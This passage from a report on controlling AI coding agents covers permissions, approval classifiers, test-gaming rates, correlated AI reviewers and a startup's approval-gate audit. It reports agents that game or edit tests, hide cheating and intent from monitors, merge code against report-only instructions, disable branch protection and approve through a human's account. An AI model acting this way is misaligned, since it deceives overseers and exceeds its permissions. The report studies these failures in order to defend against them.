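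Minimal permissions mean different things at different stages. Applied to the four stages, the advice from OWASP and Clinton leads to roughly this division:

| Stage | What the agent needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Read the code, the request and selected logs; write notes | Permission to edit code or change live systems |
| Planning | Read the same material; write a draft plan | Permission to edit code or approve the plan |
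| Implementation | Edit the permitted files on its own branch; run tests in a sandbox; download approved packages; open a pull request | Live data or passwords; permission to merge, or to change the pipeline or its own standing instructions |
| Validation | Read the finished code and the criteria; run it in a fresh sandbox; record results | Permission to edit the code or tests, or to deploy |

Permissions should expire at the end of each stage. Otherwise an agent that works through all four stages would accumulate permissions, and by the validation stage it could rewrite the code it was supposed to check. None of the stages requires the deployment key, so a separate release program can hold it and use it only after the last gate.

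An agent could leak confidential data even during analysis, which looks like the safest stage because the agent only reads. Logs can contain customers' names or passwords, and an agent with open internet access could send them out. Reading confidential material and contacting the outside world are more dangerous together than apart, so a company might allow an agent only one of the two in a given stage.

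### Asking a person about every action

A company can require approval for actions that remain risky even with narrow permissions. The simplest policy is to require approval for every action, and Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Sandboxing avoids the interruptions, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

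Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. As with change advisory boards, the approval rate alone does not show whether the check works, since most of the commands are probably safe.

To find out, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did not run the dangerous command.) Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The published totals imply these results:

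| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. Fatigue accounts for part of the testers' low rate. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even 17% is very low, which suggests that fewer interruptions alone would not make people good at spotting dangerous commands.

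These figures come from the company that sells the classifier. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own projects. The published results leave out how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it blocked only about 0.4% of safe actions in a separate measurement on real traffic.

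In Anthropic's data from real use, harmful actions were also less common with the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

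Constant permission requests also lead people to turn the checks off. About 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default on several of its plans. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Inside the company, it stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. It also stopped an agent that needed only read access to billing from taking full administrative control.

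After a block, the agent may look for another way to do the task. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps work moving, but the "persistence" that Anthropic found in October is a reason for caution, because the next route may be safer or may only be one that the classifier fails to recognise. In its evaluations, Anthropic treats attempts to escape the test environment more strictly. A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task after one block makes sense when the attempt itself is a warning sign, but doing so after every block would waste a lot of ordinary programming work.

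The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so it cannot replace narrow permissions. At the shop, the agent should have a payment key that works only for test payments. A person can then decide on the few remaining irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records, using a note that states exactly what will be deleted and whether a tested backup exists. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

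People may examine rare, well-explained requests more closely than routine commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to act. But they may reject many of those plans because they want a different design, not because they noticed a danger. Anthropic's experiment also did not test how well people judge rare, well-explained requests.

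## Can tests and AI reviewers judge an agent's work independently?

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do while it works, but somebody still has to decide whether the finished code is good. Companies mostly use tests for this, and increasingly have other AI models review the code. Tests are weaker evidence when the agent can see or change them, and a reviewer adds little if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

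### How an agent can pass a test without solving the problem

A coding agent usually revises its code and reruns the acceptance tests until they all pass. This loop makes agents productive, but it selects for code that passes the tests, whether or not that code solves the problem. If the real fix is hard and a shortcut also passes, the agent can stop at the shortcut. This is called reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing what it was meant to measure.

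At the online shop, the service must charge a card only once when two requests with the same order number arrive within 24 hours. Suppose the acceptance test sends order 1001 twice and counts the charges. An honest agent might keep a list of recent order numbers in the server's memory. The code passes because the test runs on one server, but the live shop has two, and a repeated request that reaches the other one produces a second charge. The agent tried to solve the problem, and its code happened to pass because the test was incomplete.

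The results page looks the same if the agent cheats. The agent might change the test to expect two charges, or mark it to be skipped. It might add a special case that returns the saved receipt for order 1001, while every other order is still charged twice. It might also misuse a mock, a stand-in for a real component. Programmers use mocks for good reasons, such as testing payments without moving money. But if the agent replaces the code that should prevent the second charge with a mock that always reports one charge, the test checks only the mock.

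A reviewer can expose a special case by changing test details that should not matter. If the test uses order 2417 and a different price, the special-cased code fails at once, while the version with the honest mistake passes until a second server is involved. Both problems call for a better test, but the special case is also a reason to recheck everything else the agent did in that session.

### How often do agents cheat?

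In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
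| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Rates also differ greatly between models from the same company, so a team that changes models needs to measure the rate again.

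Gray Swan's figures cover more than gaming tests, so they are not rates of test tampering. According to Faisal, cheating also includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

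Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. A Chinese account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the rate of attempted cheating between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some agents searched the internet for existing solutions, and others probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

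Ordinary users rarely report test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, and only 45 describe it. An AI model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified them. The count may also be low because users are less likely to notice a weakened test than a deleted folder.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

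Agents in a team often read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what happens when some of that work was produced by cheating. Each programming problem contained a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

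When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single sentence in the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, was enough to make many agents cheat. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record did. Many companies give their agents similar instructions, for example that a change can merge once the checks pass.

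Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, but this did not fully stop cheating from spreading. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, because they copied the same code much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected". But even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

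The habit of cheating carried over to new work, but mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A company can therefore limit the spread by starting a new agent for each task and keeping rejected cheats out of shared records.

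Warnings from honest agents also helped, especially early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and after two warnings it fell to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The 94% is also not a forecast for ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass.

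### Would a maintainer accept code that passes?

Even without cheating, code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI models. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports that Prifti and colleagues also used. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

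Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually merged. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would divide that by 68% and score the model at 50%.

Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A company might tolerate a clumsy fix on an internal web page, but in an infusion pump, hard-to-follow code makes the next change more dangerous.

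Test failures were much more reliable than passes. The maintainers also examined 31 failed patches for 27 bugs and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would. But it also helped them, because the maintainers ignored whether a patch included proper tests of its own. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so that part of the gap may be closing.

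### Tests that are harder to game

The simplest remedy is for someone other than the coding agent to write the tests from the requirements before any code exists. This prevents the agent from writing tests to fit its own mistakes, and the aviation rules on independence follow the same logic. But the test author can still misread the requirements in the same way as the agent, particularly if the author is another copy of the same model. The agent can also write special cases to pass any test it can see.

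A pipeline with locked tests runs a protected copy of them and ignores any changes the agent makes. Consort does this by freezing the approved tests. A lock stops the agent from altering or skipping a test, but not from writing special cases into its code to pass one. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could cheat just by writing code that fitted the faulty test.

If the agent cannot see the tests at all, it cannot tailor its code to them, but it also gets less help when it makes an honest mistake. If the pipeline reports each failure in detail, the agent can work out what the hidden tests contain after enough attempts, so a team needs to keep some tests for a single final run. The tests must also be stored where the agent cannot access them. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves an evaluation task with information it was not supposed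 to have. In a company, that could happen if the hidden tests were in an old branch of the repository.

Hidden tests can also be wrong, and an agent has no way to report errors in tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict and rejected correct work for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned. Others were too weak and accepted incomplete work. Five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark.

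The best models had passed 80.3% of this benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the models passed. The models may have written incomplete code that a weak test accepted, guessed an unstated requirement, or seen the answer during training. We can't tell which from the score alone.

Checks against real data are harder to game because the inputs are varied. The shop could run last month's payment requests through the old and new software with charging turned off, and have a person inspect every difference. This could also reveal a mistake in the acceptance criteria. The payment page gives each press of the button a new order number, so the recorded data would contain pairs of charges to the same customer for the same basket, seconds apart. A test derived from the written criterion would not cover them.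 However, past data covers only what has already happened, and the customers' details in it need the same protection as in any other use.

Formal proof is the strongest check. Engineers state a property in mathematical language, and a program checks a proof that the code satisfies it for every possible input. An agent cannot write a special case for order 1001 if the proof covers all order numbers. But somebody has to prevent the agent from changing the stated property, or it could prove something weaker. The proof also holds only under its assumptions, such as how the bank's system responds. Like a test, a proof would not reveal the shop's mistaken assumption about order numbers.

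A team can get part of the benefit with less effort by testing rules that must always hold. Clinton gives the example "user A can never read user B's data", which Anthropic tests separately from its AI code reviews.

### What do AI reviewers catch?

A reviewer can catch things that a test cannot, such as a line of code that mentions order 1001. Vaid's reviewer did this well, but it was checking for blatant cheats on short problems. There is more evidence from real projects on how people respond to AI reviews than on how many bugs the reviews catch.

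Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared GitHub pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval. Developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Among 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers closed without merging, 60% had reviews in which fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial issue.

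This does not show that AI reviews cause pull requests to fail. People may not review a change they don't intend to merge, which would leave it with only an automatic review. A low merge rate could also be a good sign if the reviewers had found serious bugs. The researchers identified substantial comments partly by keywords, such as those for crashes and security flaws, so they may have missed useful comments that used different words.

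AI reviewers often check work from their own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI tool had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the same product did both. The share varied widely by product. Copilot reviewed most of its own pull requests, while other products reviewed almost all of Claude Code's. The study did not measure accuracy, and one product can run several models, so the writer and reviewer may have been different models even when the product was the same. People may also have reviewed many of these changes.

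Models are not very good at judging their own work. In Zou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little from choosing among its own attempts. Prifti and colleagues cite research showing that models favour their own output when judging.

### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

A company might try to make up for a weak reviewer by adding more. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same defects. Prifti and colleagues give a formula for the chance that all of them miss one:

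*P* = *p*<sup>*K*</sup> + *r*(*p* − *p*<sup>*K*</sup>)

Here *K* is the number of reviewers, *p* is the share of defects each one misses, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 to 1. Under the formula, the reviewers behave like a single reviewer in a share *r* of cases, and all miss the defect with probability *p*. In the other cases they are independent, and all miss it with probability *p*<sup>*K*</sup>.

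Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of defects, so *p* = 0.2. The chance that three independent reviewers all miss a defect is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If *r* is 0.5 instead, the chance is 0.008 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.008), or 10.4%.

| Correlation | Defects that three reviewers all miss | Defects that five reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
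| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the miss rate of three reviewers. At 0.5, two extra reviewers make almost no difference. The miss rate cannot fall below *r* × *p*, which is 10% in this case, however many reviewers a company adds. To get below that, the company has to find reviewers that make different mistakes or improve the ones it has.

Engineers have known since at least the 1980s that separately written programs may not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Many of the students had trouble with the same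 parts of the problem.

AI reviewers have that problem and also share training. Copies of a model have identical training, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Prifti and colleagues expect different methods of checking to lower the correlation but not eliminate it. They confirm in simulations that the formula works as intended, but leave the correlation between real models to separate research.

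A company can estimate the correlation for its own reviewers by planting known defects. Suppose it plants 200 and each of three reviewers misses 40. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one or two of the same defects. If all three miss the same 20, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5, and the three reviewers are worth little more than one. The estimate applies only to defects like the planted ones.

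### Blocking good work

Adding reviewers also changes how much good work gets through. Suppose again that three independent reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes, and also object to 10% of good ones.

| Rule for blocking a change | Bad changes that pass | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer objects | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.1% |

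If 100 out of 1,000 changes are bad, the strictest rule lets about one bad change through but blocks 244 good ones. About seven in ten of its objections are false alarms, so people may start to dismiss them. The two-objection rule lets ten bad changes through and blocks only 25 good ones. The maker of an infusion pump might reasonably choose the strictest rule and pay engineers to sort out the false alarms, but the shop probably would not for a change to its page colours.

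Poor reviewers make this choice much worse. Prifti and colleagues simulated three validators that were right only half the time. Requiring all three to approve let through 1.6% of bad tasks but stopped 87.6% of good ones. Requiring only one approval let through 10.5% of bad tasks and still stopped 52.5% of good ones, mostly because a single "blocker" halts the work under either rule.

False alarms can also damage good code. An agent will usually change its work until the reviewer's objection disappears, even if the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer's verdict then becomes a target, just as a visible test does. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model during training for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

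### Anthropic's review agents

According to Clinton, Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and several review agents examine each pull request, each looking for a narrow type of problem. The share of pull requests that receive substantial comments has risen from 16% to 54%, which Anthropic attributes to a rule that an agent must write a proof that its finding is valid. The company estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

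The 54% measures how often the agents comment, not how often they are right. The proofs should reduce false alarms, but Clinton gives no figures for false alarms or missed defects, so nobody outside the company can place these agents in the table above.

The estimate about past incidents is more informative because it concerns real failures. Catching a third of the bugs that slipped past earlier checks would be a worthwhile improvement, though most would still have got through. The result may be inflated, because the review agents can consult records of past incidents, and an agent that has read about a bug can find it more easily. Clinton does not say whether Anthropic removed those records for the comparison.

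Clinton also writes that the agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task. Separate tasks and contexts probably make their mistakes less correlated. But if the agents all run on Claude, which also wrote most of the code, they are likely to share some blind spots. Knight and Leveson found common failures even among people who had never worked together.

Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in presenting them as good reviewers, but it uses them more cautiously than that would suggest. A person must approve a new review agent's comments until the agent has earned trust. Staff also try to slip malicious changes past the agent, and people check a sample of its approvals, with more attention to risky code. The results of the malicious-change tests could be used to measure how often several agents miss the same defect, but the company has not published them.

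## What does a human approval show when agents do most of the work?

Even companies that run many AI reviewers usually require a person to approve code before it goes live. GitHub stores that approval as an account name, a version of the code and a time. Auditors treat it as evidence that a second person examined the change. The evidence is weaker if an agent can approve through a person's account, and a person who approves a change may have read very little of it.

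### A startup that checked its own gate

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company's software extracts figures from borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The rest of the team was two software engineers, who reviewed pull requests and wrote code with agents of their own. Manji directed many Claude Code agents at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests, and an orchestrator merged finished work. These agents all acted through Manji's GitHub account, which had administrator rights.

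While preparing for a SOC 2 audit, Bashi AI chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence that it controlled code changes. Branch protection on main and production required one such approval and a passing run of a named test check.

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents contributed to 657 of them, as shown by explicit markers or inferred from the account that opened the pull request. Manji then compared GitHub's records with transcripts of the agents' work to see which approvals and merges an agent carried out. The transcripts go back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. A hand check of 30 matches between the two sources found one error.

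For each merge, Manji recalculated whether two conditions held:

- An account other than the author's had approved the exact version that the team merged, before the merge, and the approval still stood.
- The latest run of the required check on that same version had started, finished and passed before the merge.

From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals, on a quarter of the pull requests, because someone changed the code after approval. The team approved all but one of those pull requests again before merging.

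The calculation checks both conditions that branch protection should already enforce. It works even when branch protection is off, so it can find merges that bypassed the gate. The table leaves out routine updates by a dependency bot.

| Period | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
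| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. The six late exceptions were merges between working branches, which the rule did not cover. On 14 October the orchestrator combined seven pull requests in 58 seconds, before the tests had started on six of the new versions. An engineer then approved the combined change of 1,325 lines before it entered the main branch. The gate worked as designed, but GitHub's records don't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

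### Who decided?

All 263 merges into the main branch in the last period met the rule. Manji then sorted them by whose approval they depended on.

| Valid approval from | Pull request opened through | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's account, by an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent's work | 57 |
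| The lead's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

For 71 merges (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of these, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub still showed one colleague approving another's work.

Manji personally made some of the approval decisions that agents submitted for the 71 changes, but left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now work out how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept. Agents may also have made some of the approval decisions for the other 192 merges, since Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

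Conversely, a merge logged under a bot's name may reflect a person's decision. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools and found 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of these, a person had finished reviewing the change before the bot merged it, so the bot probably only carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but someone may have configured the repository to merge whatever passed its tests. Account names are therefore poor evidence of who made a decision. They also don't show how good the decision was, since a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in the study's data.

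A recorded approval can omit the reviewer's conditions, even when a person certainly gave it. On 16 October an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to supply one of the fixes. A reviewer who wants a condition met has to request changes, which blocks the merge, and approve only once the condition is met.

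### An agent that was told only to report

On 19 August, an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, despite explicit instructions to do research, report back and take no action. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Branch protection would now stop an unapproved merge into the main branch, but an agent could still merge an approved change against its instructions.

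The team responded to such incidents by writing rules for later agents to read. Of 45 standing corrections between 21 September and 8 October, a technical mechanism fully backed three and partly backed seven. The other 35 were instructions only, which Hartman would call persuasion. (An AI model helped to classify them, and no second person checked the result.)

The agents' credentials also let them change the branch-protection settings, so an agent could suspend the rule it was working under. An agent's script did this for one merge on 29 September, and agents did it repeatedly on 30 September and 1 October, during recorded emergency security work. Over the whole second period, 17 merges entered protected branches without the required evidence. The team later approved 13 of them but never approved the other four. With protection off, the merge script was the only safeguard left, and it wrongly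 recorded four merges as having passed their tests because it read a summary status instead of the required check.

These weaknesses existed before agents, since people have long shared passwords and written scripts that read the wrong status. Agents made them matter more often by running the same routines many times a day.

### Who reviews agents' code in public repositories?

Bashi AI is one small company, and its fully enforced period lasted two weeks. Public repositories offer much larger samples but less information about each decision. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined who reviewed pull requests in popular GitHub projects and compared agents' pull requests with people's within the same set of projects.

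| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Across all projects, only 16% of agents' pull requests had any recorded human review. In projects where both agents and people wrote code, people took part about equally often whoever had written it, so the low overall figure seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on people's work.

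The missing reviews may also have happened without being recorded. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer may have read and approved it without commenting. The person who started the agent may also have checked the code before the pull request existed.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The study also found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for people's work.

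Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did, although this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The review rate fell below 30% for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter.

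Those high-volume accounts complicate the comparison. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume, whether or not they used AI, and people had reviewed only about half of their changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. In a fixed set of active repositories, the human review rate fell less, to about 40%.

By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183% over the same period, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before but spread them over far more code.

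An agent with its own account can face a stricter gate than a person. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests for performance improvements in five repositories. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Once approved, about 95% of both were merged. Among requests without approval, 61% of the people's were merged, usually by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. In one project, the same code deletion went through under a person's name but stalled under a bot's.

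Studies of public repositories also depend on recognising agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counted 27,842 pull requests from "silent" agents and 10,779 that disclosed the agent. A study that relied on disclosure would count most of these pull requests as human work.

### What do reviewers say they check?

Surveys can cover reading and reasoning that leave no trace in a repository. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI.

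| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect the tests for difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Many reviewers apparently trust tests less when an agent may have written them, and they are more likely to inspect those tests. They also want to know who will be responsible for the code. Unclear ownership was a leading reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had.

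These answers are about habits, and controlled experiments give less evidence that reviewers treat AI-written code more strictly. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) likewise found that an "AI used" label did not bias ratings of code, but the author's job title did. The job-title result is directly relevant to shared accounts like the one at Bashi AI, where engineers were reviewing agents' work that appeared under their own manager's name.

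An author normally helps a reviewer by explaining the change, but can't always do so. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 24% of developers said that authors could not explain or justify a change about half the time or more, and 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code that often.

### When does review add something?

Manji asked Bashi AI's two engineers similar questions, and both said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One engineer ran an agent-built test that had passed in the automated pipeline, and it failed three out of five times. The engineer called the pass "green by luck", and the team fixed the test before merging. The other engineer gave the example of boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the program should accept, and found little use in reading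 the changed lines alone, "like a model would".

Approving the same code again after a routine update also added little. Two people are a tiny sample, and Manji is their manager, which may have softened their criticism. But their answer fits the shop's double charge, because the changed lines can look correct to every reader while the payment page creates a new order number each time the button is pressed. Only someone who tries the page would notice.

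Neither engineer claimed to read every line. One has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings against real data and decides whether to approve. This should catch many of the agents' false alarms, but it is less likely to catch problems they don't report.

That weakness is a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the tool did not flag. A reviewer at the shop makes an error of commission by accepting a harmful correction from an AI reviewer, and an error of omission by overlooking the payment page because the AI never mentioned it.

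*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some of them starting from an AI-written review. The developers who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it had pointed out and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews helped developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

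The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. They were labelling data, not reviewing code, but the result is a concern for code review too. Testing a change against real data takes more work than agreeing with a well-written summary, so reviewers may be most tempted to skip the most useful reviews.

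Reviewers may also relax as they gain experience with agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

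Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good agents would still inspect the code as carefully. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the agents improved, a careful reviewer would find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more often. The study didn't measure code quality over time, so it cannot rule this out. Its findings also don't contradict Agarwal and Miller's finding that more agent pull requests now receive human review, since reviews can become more common and more superficial at the same time.

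Two countermeasures have some support from research outside code review. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. A reviewer could therefore note their own concerns before opening the AI's review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability is hard to establish when nobody knows whose decision an approval represents.

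### Recording the decision as well as the account

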